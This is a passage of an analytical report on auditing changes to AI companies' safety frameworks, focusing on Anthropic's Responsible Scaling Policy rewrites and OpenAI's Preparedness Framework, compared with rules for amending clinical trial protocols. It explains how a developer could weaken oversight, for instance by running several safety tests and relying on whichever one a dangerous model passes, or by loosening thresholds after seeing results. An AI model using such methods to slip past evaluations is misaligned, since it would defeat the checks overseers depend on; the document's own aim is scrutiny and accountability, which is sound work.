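OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the day after publishing the new framework. Although the timing looked bad, the clause could not have affected either launch, because OpenAI assessed both models as below the High threshold in every area. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology that July, when it released ChatGPT agent with the corresponding safeguards.

If OpenAI ever uses the clause as written, outsiders should treat the adjustment as planned, because the company set the conditions beforehand. Outsiders could infer little from this about the size of the adjustment, which the clause leaves open, or about whether commercial pressure was the real reason for it. Adding the clause also needs its own explanation, because it loosened the 2023 rule and OpenAI had not announced in advance that it would take rivals' behaviour into account.

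OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. A valid use requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that the company has not formally invoked it. Rivals' conduct could still influence its judgement about which safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has not replaced the Preparedness Framework either. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 exists alongside it, and OpenAI was still applying the older framework in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra.

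### How often a revision falls near a release by chance

Developers release models so often that a revision made on a random date has a fair chance of falling near a release. If a company makes *k* releases a year, at least *w* days apart, a randomly dated revision has a *k* × *w* / 365 chance of falling in the *w* days before one of them. With six releases a year and the eight-day window from the Opus 4 case, the chance is 48/365, or about 13%.

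The more revisions outsiders examine, the more likely they are to find one that fell close to a release by coincidence. Anthropic made eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. If their dates were random and independent, and each had a 13% chance of falling inside the eight-day window, the probability that at least one did would be about two-thirds. The release rates below are illustrative.

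| Releases a year | One revision falls within 8 days before a release | At least one of eight revisions does | One revision falls within 30 days before a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 52% | 33% |
| 6 | 13% | 68% | 49% |
| 12 | 26% | 91% | 99% |

A critic who searches eight revisions for the one closest to a launch will usually find one close enough to criticize. The number of days before a release that count as "close" matters as much as the number of revisions. Suppose a company has six releases a year and, if it gives in to pressure, has a 60% chance of revising its framework in the last eight days before a release and a 90% chance of doing so in the last thirty. Compared with revisions made on random dates, the likelihood ratio is about 4.6 for the eight-day window and only 1.8 for the thirty-day window. An auditor should choose the window before looking at the dates.

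It helps to count only the releases that would trigger the changed commitment. Most releases are unrelated to most clauses, as o3 was to OpenAI's clause about rivals. But Opus 4 was relevant, because it was the first model Anthropic released under the standard it had just changed. Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 611 days between its first version and that release. If the revision dates were random, a given revision would have a 1.3% chance of falling in the last eight days, and there would be about a 4% chance that at least one of the three did.

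Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation for the timing of version 2.2. But the calculation can't show whether the revision was an honest correction or a capitulation, since both tend to come just before a rule first applies.

With enough revisions, an auditor could check whether loosenings or tightenings fall closer to the releases they would apply to. Chance and the workload before a launch should affect both about equally, so a large difference would be hard to explain innocently. Anthropic's eight revisions are too few for this test. Zhu's 306 changes across seven companies look more promising, but many shared an effective date with others, so they provide far fewer than 306 independent dates.

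## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the case for judging changes on their merits

An auditor can seldom tell from dates alone why a company loosened a commitment, so they also have to weigh the company's reasons. Anthropic published unusually detailed reasons for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, went further, arguing that people should judge any such change by whether the new policy is better and not treat loosening as suspect in itself.

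### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates two sets of safeguards. The first is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second is more demanding, and is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it will argue for the industry-wide measures but can't commit to following them alone.

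| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose risks Anthropic can't keep acceptable | Anthropic pauses training or deployment | No general duty to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set for two capability levels ahead, though only loosely | Set for the next level only |
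| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's work | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such duty |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Overall risk assessments | No regular series | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No public list with target dates | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which isn't binding |

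Anthropic also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and the yearly outside check on procedure. It added a category for sabotage by AI systems and stopped covering nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for dropping them.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports cover some models it uses only in-house. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals would impose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both approve the report, which gives the trust a veto it lacks over changes to the policy.

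An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. In them, a "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises | Would it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
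| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation it says it wants to prepare for. The rewrite also changed the default when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. Under version 2, it had to pause unless it could point to another developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Now it may proceed unless it has strong evidence about every serious competitor, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

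### The published reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. Its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported also produced ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

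Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models crossed thresholds, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it said that a single company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards. It acknowledged that it could have defined those safeguards so that compliance was easy, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for rejecting that option, because outsiders would have found a diluted definition much harder to notice than a dropped promise.

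The evidence for the third reason doesn't quite match the change. Anthropic quotes a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that calls the security standard SL5 "currently not possible". But the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly SL4, one step lower. Karnofsky supplies the missing argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. So Anthropic could perhaps have met the standard, but not while keeping up with its rivals.

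Anthropic says in the policy that a collective action problem drove the change. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky, however, said the rewrite was primarily meant to fix design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known.

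These accounts are compatible, but they matter differently to an auditor. Anthropic learned that the thresholds were ambiguous by using the policy, but it didn't need to use the policy to learn about the danger of competition from less careful rivals, which METR had discussed in 2023. The board had found the commitment mistaken if it acted because a lone pause would make the world less safe, but it capitulated if it acted because Anthropic would lose its position by pausing. Even the directors might struggle to separate these motives, because Anthropic believes that its position is itself good for safety.

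### Whether anyone had planned it

METR's 2023 introduction to responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky helped develop, included an escape clause for companies to copy. A company could keep scaling up its models in some scenarios if it believed other developers posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe, and it would remain accountable for the decision. Karnofsky now thinks this text relied too much on tests to reveal danger clearly, and he would tone down its language about immediate risk.

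Anthropic's first two policies had their own, differently worded escape clauses. Under version 2, Anthropic would also have had to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Anthropic didn't invoke an escape clause in February 2026. It said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others race on, had not yet arisen, and Karnofsky denied that current systems posed a high risk of catastrophe. The escape clauses show that METR and Anthropic foresaw a developer loosening its safeguards under pressure from rivals, but they don't show a plan to delete the promise before that pressure arrived. In Bordo and Kydland's terms, a government follows its rule if it suspends gold convertibility during a war, but not if it abolishes convertibility in peacetime because a war looks likely.

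Anthropic also says it always planned the policy as a "living document". That is true of the policy as a whole, but in the October 2024 changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic said the policy was becoming more flexible "while maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would change its methods but keep its central promise.

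Karnofsky is more specific and says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. If the date is right, he wanted the change about three months before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and a year before it adopted version 3.0. That would make it less likely that the rewrite was a last-minute reaction. The timing matters because, by Amodei's later account, Anthropic first had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month the rewrite took effect.

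But Karnofsky published the date only when he was defending the result, and it concerns his own view, not the board's. Documents from 2025 could confirm the date and show what reasons he gave at the time. The date is also awkward for Anthropic, which issued versions 2.1 and 2.2 in March and May 2025 with the pause commitment intact, while Karnofsky, whom it had hired to work mainly on the policy, was arguing internally to remove that commitment. An early private intention to drop a commitment doesn't make the revision planned in a way that helps the people relying on it.

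### Karnofsky's argument and its critics

Karnofsky begins with how hard it is to write good rules for technology that doesn't exist yet. He thinks Anthropic's promise to make its models resist jailbreaks worked well because the target was ambitious but achievable and led many teams to cooperate. The promise of ASL-3 security worked less well. Anthropic put great effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that the company neglected duller measures that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

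Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard had to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky calls that aim unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic had defended version 2.2's disputed exclusion of insiders by saying that they added little risk, but Karnofsky's remark suggests that feasibility mattered too.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, agrees that the old policy was badly designed, and blames Anthropic for that. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an exchange in which another commenter observes that opponents of the rewrite talk about broken promises while its defenders talk about consequences. Habryka replies that both are right. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic should never have published it. He therefore thinks abandoning it was correct, but that people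 who break promises should be held accountable. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and says he would have wanted a far less ambitious first version had he known how people would treat revisions.

A company can make some firm promises despite uncertainty about technology. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have guaranteed a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals, or required the board to approve models above a certain capability. It could keep such promises even if its forecasts about AI turned out wrong. The difficulty of predicting safeguards is therefore a good reason to choose different commitments, but a weaker reason to make fewer of them.

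Karnofsky next argues that a severe penalty distorts the assessment that would trigger it. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. This admission goes against his interest, since it casts doubt on his employer's past assessments.

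Williams and Freund accept that the old policy created this incentive. They object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. An outside body with the power to decide when a model had crossed a threshold could have relieved the pressure while leaving the pause in place. Karnofsky answers that outside review is too new. Few organisations have both the expertise and the independence, and a company has little recourse if a reviewer judges it unfairly based on information it can't discuss in public.

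Events since then give his premise modest support. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had crossed its AI research threshold, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop work. But its models may have crossed it months earlier, so the milder penalty didn't necessarily produce a prompt admission. Williams and Freund also see a drawback in the milder penalty. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model won't get the same reaction.

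Karnofsky also defends the timing. Critics asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the promise until the last moment, in case the safeguards became achievable. He replied that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day and that the last moment might come soon. He expected that if a company waited and then used its escape clause, there would be little public alarm, because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous. He thought other developers would learn only that they could scrap commitments that became inconvenient.

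Williams and Freund fear that other developers will use Anthropic's early revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without copying the Risk Reports or the Roadmap. Because Anthropic made the change early, nobody will find out whether it would have kept its promise.

Some readers were more disappointed by what Karnofsky wrote about governments. One commenter on the EA Forum had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but accused him of shirking responsibility on regulation. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if no company can reasonably pause alone, Anthropic has all the more reason to campaign for rules that bind everyone, and that it seems to be doing less than its own reasoning implies it should. Karnofsky thinks the rewrite at least gives regulators the accurate message that companies won't keep the risks low without them.

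Karnofsky concludes that outsiders should ask whether a revision's changes are good "on the merits", without a strong presumption against loosening. He still wants some friction, though less than he encountered. Williams and Freund judge version 3.0 in roughly this way. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last, and came to view the rewrite more favourably as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading developer would slow down much on its own because of such a policy.

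Karnofsky's advice is sound for guessing at motives, since a loosening alone is only weak evidence of capitulation. But a presumption against loosening also discourages companies from breaking promises, so that other people can plan around them.

A regulator might postpone a law only if a company is at least 80% likely to pause at a certain threshold. Once the company reaches that threshold, its board might find a pause worthwhile on its merits in only three cases out of ten. Even a sincere promise to pause would then be useless to the regulator, unless the penalty for breaking it would change the board's mind in at least five of the other seven cases. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has the same problem when it promises not to build levees.

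Outsiders also know less than the company does about the merits of a change, because they read redacted reports and can't see the forecasts behind them. So it is reasonable for them to hold the company to a higher standard of proof when it loosens a promise, even if they assume the company is honest.

### Amodei's defence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the rewrite in an October 2026 post on X. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had included version 3.0 in a list of nine criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the post and reports that Amodei justified the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei wrote that many of the things Calvin objected to "are consequences of Anthropic's basic theory of change", which is that a careful company can raise the whole industry's standards, and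 can do this far more effectively if it is at the frontier.

He also listed nine decisions from the previous year that he said had improved safety at a high commercial cost, and argued that they "far outweigh" Calvin's list. One of them, a delayed release, is especially relevant to the lost pause commitment. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. During that time, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei believes the company had a lead of several months and probably lost much of it because of the delay.

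Anthropic held back again in November, nine months after it dropped the promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announced a delay of at least six weeks in the next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building it.

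These delays are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than any announcement, because a company that cared only about its lead would have had reason to avoid them. They support Karnofsky's claim that a developer may pause even without a duty to do so. However, Anthropic chose each delay at the time and can end it on its own judgement. Nobody could have predicted either delay from the text of version 3.0.

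### What outsiders can rely on between revisions

In a second post, Mowshowitz objects that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". Taken literally, this is too strong, because Anthropic does promise to keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, to publish Risk Reports on a schedule, and to delay its models in two of the situations described in the appendix. But the board can revise all of these promises. If it may do so whenever a change seems good on its merits, outsiders can only count on Anthropic to do what it later thinks best.

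Outsiders can place somewhat more trust in Anthropic's promises of disclosure. A company that stops disclosing is easier to catch than one that quietly weakens a safeguard, because outsiders can see that a report is late or a section is missing. Anthropic says it will keep its safeguards as a Risk Report describes them or report the deviation, usually in the next report. It also promises a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Its August 2026 report includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Outside review has also begun. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

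In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. This wording is weak, and it doesn't cover goals that the company could achieve but finds too expensive. Still, outsiders can check the goals against their original wording, which Anthropic archives when it completes or meaningfully changes a goal.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It gave itself until 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence" of success, and reported completing the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, so this is limited evidence. With a few years of such entries, including failures, outsiders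 could judge much better how far to trust its goals.

Karnofsky argues that commitments a company can revise at any time are still worth making because revising them is hard. This revision took him a year. Yet Anthropic made four more in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect, including the one that made its AI research threshold harder to meet. Those were much smaller, but even a small change to a threshold can decide whether a commitment binds. The difficulty Karnofsky describes came partly from people inside and outside the company who regarded the pause as a promise. If they all took his advice and dropped their presumption against loosening, the next large revision would be easier to make, and outsiders would have less reason to rely on the policy in the meantime.

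## How clinical trials handle changes to the protocol

Karnofsky wants people to judge each change to a safety framework on its merits. But medical researchers have long known that someone who has already seen the results can usually find a respectable argument for the change that suits them. The rules for clinical trials therefore also cover when a change happens and what the people making it knew at the time.

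Researchers run a trial according to a protocol, a document that sets out whom they will treat, what they will measure and how they will analyse the results. The protocol names a primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. The sponsor, often a drug company or a university, takes responsibility for the trial. In a blinded trial, the patients and usually their doctors don't know who is getting the treatment and who a placebo or an alternative.

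### Why researchers choose the outcome first

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has about a 5% chance of producing a significant result on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes and then present the best one as the primary outcome, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty outcomes it is 64%. Outcomes in real trials overlap, which lowers these figures but doesn't eliminate the problem. The calculation for each outcome is correct, and a reader who sees only the best one can't tell that the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

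The choice of statistical method creates the same opportunity. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing protocols, warns that researchers who try several methods may pick the one that gives the most "interesting" finding.

Safety tests for AI models have this weakness in reverse. If three tests each independently miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, a company that names one test in advance will wrongly clear 10% of dangerous models. If it instead runs all three and then relies on one the model passed, it will wrongly clear 27% (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). It can do this without using a bad test, and it can probably defend whichever test it picks.

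Researchers sometimes have to change a trial's protocol, and how much a change threatens the result depends on what they knew when they made it. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting finished trials, gives two examples of changes that don't depend on knowing which treatment is doing better.

In a set of eczema trials, the researchers had planned to look for a difference of 3 points on a symptom scale. New research from outside the trials, unrelated to how their own patients were doing, suggested that smaller changes were also real. The researchers therefore lowered the target to 2.5 points and increased the number of patients in each trial from 200 to 303.

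The second trial had death from any cause as its primary outcome. Its monitoring board saw that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial couldn't reach a clear answer at its planned size. The steering committee added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart disease. The board had analysed masked data, which didn't show which treatment each patient had received. If 100 of 2,000 patients have died, the total is the same whether the deaths split 50–50 or 30–70 between the two groups, so nobody can use it to choose an outcome that would favour the drug.

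Researchers who change an outcome after seeing the results for each group have no such protection. The CONSORT guide calls such a change "much more problematic", although it accepts that researchers may plan for one in an adaptive trial.

### Who has to approve a change

In the United States, the sponsor of a mid-stage or late-stage trial must submit an amendment for any change that significantly affects participants' safety, the scope of the study or its scientific quality. Examples in the federal regulation, available on the eCFR, include raising a dose and dropping a control group or safety test. Adding a safety test also requires an amendment, so a sponsor can't avoid the process by presenting a change as an improvement.

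Before a change can take effect, the sponsor has to send the amendment to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and get approval from an institutional review board, which is an ethics committee. Penn State's *Reporting Under IND (Protocol Amendments)*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that the FDA doesn't issue approvals for amendments. The ethics committee therefore gives the prior approval, although the FDA can halt a trial it considers unsafe.

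European regulators have a more direct role. Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), on EUR-Lex, a sponsor needs authorisation from national authorities for any "substantial modification", meaning a change likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights or on the reliability of the data. The sponsor must explain the reasons for the change and its consequences. Assessors can't have financial or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. For a trial in several countries, the authorities have up to 49 days to decide once the application is complete, plus up to 31 more if they need further information.

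These rules may soon change under a proposed overhaul of the regulation, which the law firm Sidley did not expect to be adopted before the end of 2026 (*Global Life Sciences Update*, 2025).

The main international standard for trials also calls for prior approval. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), states that only committee members independent of the sponsor and the investigator should vote. The sponsor may supply information but shouldn't take part in the decision, and the committee should give its reasons in writing.

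All three sets of rules make an exception for urgent dangers. An American sponsor may remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants first and notify the FDA and the ethics committee afterwards. Article 54 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* goes further and requires urgent safety measures when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefits and risks. The sponsor must then report them within seven days. A sponsor can therefore stop a dangerous dose without prior approval, but can't raise a dose without it. The international standard also exempts purely logistical or administrative changes, where local law allows.

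### What the sponsor has to write down

Outsiders need a record of each change as well as someone to approve it. The ICH adopted a standard protocol template, M11, in November 2025, and the American version is FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026). The template's amendment table has a row for each change, with a description, a brief reason and the section of the protocol affected. The sponsor also chooses a main reason for the amendment from a fixed list, and has to classify any change to the primary outcome as a change of strategy. In two separate yes-or-no questions, the sponsor states whether the amendment is likely to substantially affect participants' safety or rights, and whether it is likely to substantially affect the reliability of the data.

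The sponsor also records roughly what share of participants had enrolled when it approved the amendment. If 5% had enrolled, the trial had produced few results that could have prompted the change. At 95%, most of the data might already exist, although the enrollment figure doesn't show whether anyone had looked at it.

Sponsors move details of earlier amendments to a section at the back of the protocol, so the latest version contains a history of changes. But they don't have to itemise "minor edits such as clarifications" in the table. A sponsor could therefore leave out a substantive change by calling it a clarification, and an AI company could do the same with its framework.

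Leading medical journals and the law in many countries also require researchers to enter a trial in a public registry before they recruit the first participant. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, sponsors can update an entry, but anyone can still read the earlier versions and see when each one appeared. If a sponsor changes the primary outcome, readers can still find the old one.

Two checklists cover what researchers should write themselves. One of them, SPIRIT, is for protocols, and each version should have a date, a version number and a list of changes with reasons. In one example that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reproduce, the researchers had planned to measure how long patients stayed on a ventilator after surgery. In March 2022 they switched to counting patients who stayed on one for more than seven days, because hospitals already recorded that complication reliably. Outsiders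 could check this reason by examining the hospital records.

The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which replaced the 2010 edition, is a 30-item checklist for published trial results. It lists important changes made after the trial began, and the reasons for them, among the items to report. The accompanying guide adds that researchers should report when they made each change, since a change made before unblinding may carry a different risk of bias from one made afterwards.

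### Adaptive designs

In an adaptive trial, researchers write the rules for changing the trial before it begins. They can plan to add participants, drop a treatment or stop early, depending on what an interim analysis shows. This is the closest medical equivalent of a planned revision to a safety framework.

Researchers decide in advance when they will look at the data and what they will do in response to each result. They also have to correct for looking more than once. Suppose they test a useless drug halfway through and again at the end, and count a p-value below 0.05 as a success either time. The p-value is the probability that a useless drug would produce a result at least as striking as the one observed. With two looks, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. One protocol that Hróbjartsson and colleagues quote avoids this by allowing the trial to stop halfway only if the p-value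 is below 0.0054.

They also quote the protocol of a Kenyan trial of a mosquito repellent against malaria. The protocol has a full set of rules for the trial's interim analysis. The rules use one-sided p-values, which count only differences in the repellent's favour.

| p-value at the halfway point | What may happen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00882 | The trial can stop because the repellent works |
| Between 0.00882 and 0.3450 | The trial continues |
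| Above 0.3450 | The trial can stop because success has become unlikely |

If the trial runs to the end, the final test of the repellent has to give a p-value below 0.04668, rather than the usual 0.05, to compensate for the researchers' early look at the data.

The last safeguard is to keep interim results away from people with a stake in them. Many trials have a data monitoring committee, which reviews the results and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. Its members should be independent of the sponsor and the investigators. In a trial of patients with a chronic lung disease, the committee reviews safety after 200, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 patients have enrolled. Its members don't know which group is which unless they see a difference that makes it necessary to find out. The committee then sends a short report with a recommendation to the trial's leaders, who make the final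 decision.

Trials don't always achieve this separation. In the malaria trial, the sponsor, the funder and the company SC Johnson can all see the interim results, and the sponsor decides whether to stop for success or failure. That leaves the written thresholds as the main protection against a self-serving decision. An AI company's position is closer to this one, since it will nearly always see its own results.

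An annual review of a safety framework is much weaker than an adaptive design because it sets only a date in advance. A company could get closer by stating in writing, before it tests a model, that it will replace a biology test if outside experts disagree with more than a tenth of the answer key. It would also have to name the replacement and keep the same consequence for a model that fails the new test.

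### How well the rules work

Amendments are common. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite studies in which 34% to 59% of trials changed their protocol after the ethics committee first approved it. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which collects data from drug companies, found that the share of protocols with at least one amendment rose from 57% in the mid-2010s to 76% by the early 2020s. Reviews of industry trials have concluded that more careful planning could have prevented a third to a half of amendments. An auditor should therefore treat an amendment as routine until something more specific looks wrong.

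More worryingly, some researchers don't disclose their changes. In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the published reports of 102 trials with the protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in the mid-1990s. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. Outcomes measuring a treatment's benefits had more than twice the odds of being fully reported if they were statistically significant, which suggests that the results influenced what the researchers published. When Chan's team asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who answered said no, although the documents showed that they had.

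A later study of 48 trials funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research found that primary outcomes differed in 40% of them. According to the CONSORT guide, none of the reports in either group of trials mentioned the changes.

Chan's trials began before journals required registration, so reporting might have improved since. In 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues tested this in the COMPare project. For six weeks, they checked every new trial in five leading medical journals against its registry entry or a protocol from before the trial began. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a letter of correction. The journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none, even though all five journals had endorsed CONSORT. Outsiders had found the changes easily enough,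 but they could not make editors act on them.

Holst and colleagues (2023) used the registries' version histories to examine 1,746 trials at German university hospitals, and found that 23% had changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. They also compared the registry with the published paper for a random sample of 292 trials. In that sample, 161 trials had changed a primary outcome at some point, either within the registry or between the registry and the paper. In 41 of those, the final registry entry matched the paper, so a reader could find the change only by looking at earlier versions of the entry. Only two of the 161 papers disclosed the change.

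These studies show that prior approval and disclosure rules have not stopped researchers from making changes without telling their readers. Nobody could have measured the problem without dated protocols and registry entries. The studies can't show how many of the changes were dishonest, because some registry entries are vague or out of date and researchers may have had good reasons that they failed to report. They also can't show how much worse reporting would be without the rules, because they don't compare trials that follow the rules with similar trials that have no such rules.

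### Before or after the results

An auditor of safety frameworks should likewise ask whether the company changed a commitment before or after it saw the evaluation results that would trigger that commitment. The auditor needs three dates: when the company decided on the change, when the results first existed, and when the decision-makers learned of them. The publication date gives only the latest possible date for the decision, because a company may decide on a revision months before publishing it.

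| When the company settled on a loosening | Equivalent in a trial | What an auditor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing, under a rule naming the finding and the replacement | A change in an adaptive design | Strong evidence of a planned revision |
| Before testing, because of outside research or tests on older models | A change based on outside evidence or masked data | Some evidence against capitulation |
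| After the decision-makers saw results that would trigger the commitment | A change based on unblinded data | Reason for suspicion, unless evidence independent of those results also supports the change |

Older models can partly substitute for masked data. A company can run a test on models it has already released to see whether scores vary between attempts or whether experts dispute the answers. This shows how good the test is without revealing whether the new model is dangerous. If the company fixes any flaws it finds before testing the new model, it has less chance to choose fixes that produce the result it wants.

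Neither answer settles the matter alone, since an honest correction can come late and a capitulation early.

Anthropic changed its AI research threshold in July 2026 with version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table below treats that version as a protocol amendment and fills in the main M11 fields to show how much outsiders can establish about the change.

| M11 field | Entry for version 3.4 |
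|---|---|
| Change | AI progress must be at least twice the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, as well as twice the pace it would now expect without such help |
| Reason | Under the old wording, steady or slowing progress could meet the threshold if AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere |
| Section | The threshold for automated AI research |
| Likely to have a substantial impact on safety? | Arguably yes, because fewer situations now meet the threshold |
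| Share of the data collected when the company approved the change | Not public |

In its changelog, Anthropic gives the change, the reason and the section affected, so its disclosure compares well with that of most of the trials Holst's team studied. But it leaves out how close its models were to the threshold at the time, which is the information that bears most directly on motive. METR later judged that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision took effect, so most of the progress behind that judgement must have happened before the revision. This is like amending a trial's protocol when nearly all the participants have enrolled.

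However, Anthropic may not have measured the progress by then. If an internal estimate from June put the acceleration close to a factor of two, and the people who approved the new wording had seen it, they knew the relevant result when they changed the threshold. If the company made its first serious estimate while preparing the August Risk Report, they probably didn't know it. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing its dated estimates from April to July and saying who had received them. Based on the public evidence, an auditor should record the answer as unknown.

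### Where the comparison breaks down

Anthropic could not have fully blinded itself to the result. A doctor in a blinded trial may treat patients for years without knowing which drug each one is taking. AI developers, however, watch a model's performance throughout training and use early versions in their own work. They can also forecast its abilities from smaller models, so they often have a good idea of the result before a formal evaluation begins.

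The order of events is less informative for AI than in medicine, because a company's staff may be able to predict a model's test results from using it. A company could loosen a threshold in May, test the model in June and truthfully say that it had no results when it made the change, even if everyone involved expected the model to cross the old threshold. An outside evaluator could help by keeping the scores of a formal test secret until the company had finalized its rules, but the staff would still know what they had learned by using the model. The auditor therefore also needs to ask about forecasts and informal tests.

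Safety frameworks also have no natural end, whereas a trial protocol usually ends with a final analysis. A framework covers one model after another, so a change can come after the results for one model and before those for the next. For example, a company may learn from its spring model that a test is unreliable and replace it before testing its autumn model. Whether this counts as a change after the results depends on which model's release the old test would have blocked. If the spring model had failed the test and was still awaiting release, the company had a reason to want the test removed. An auditor should identify the model and what triggered the change before comparing dates.

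The biggest difference from clinical trials is that no regulator or ethics committee has to approve a change to a safety framework before it takes effect. Developers have legal duties to give notice and disclose, but not to get permission. When Anthropic's board approves a revision, it is like a trial sponsor approving its own protocol amendment.

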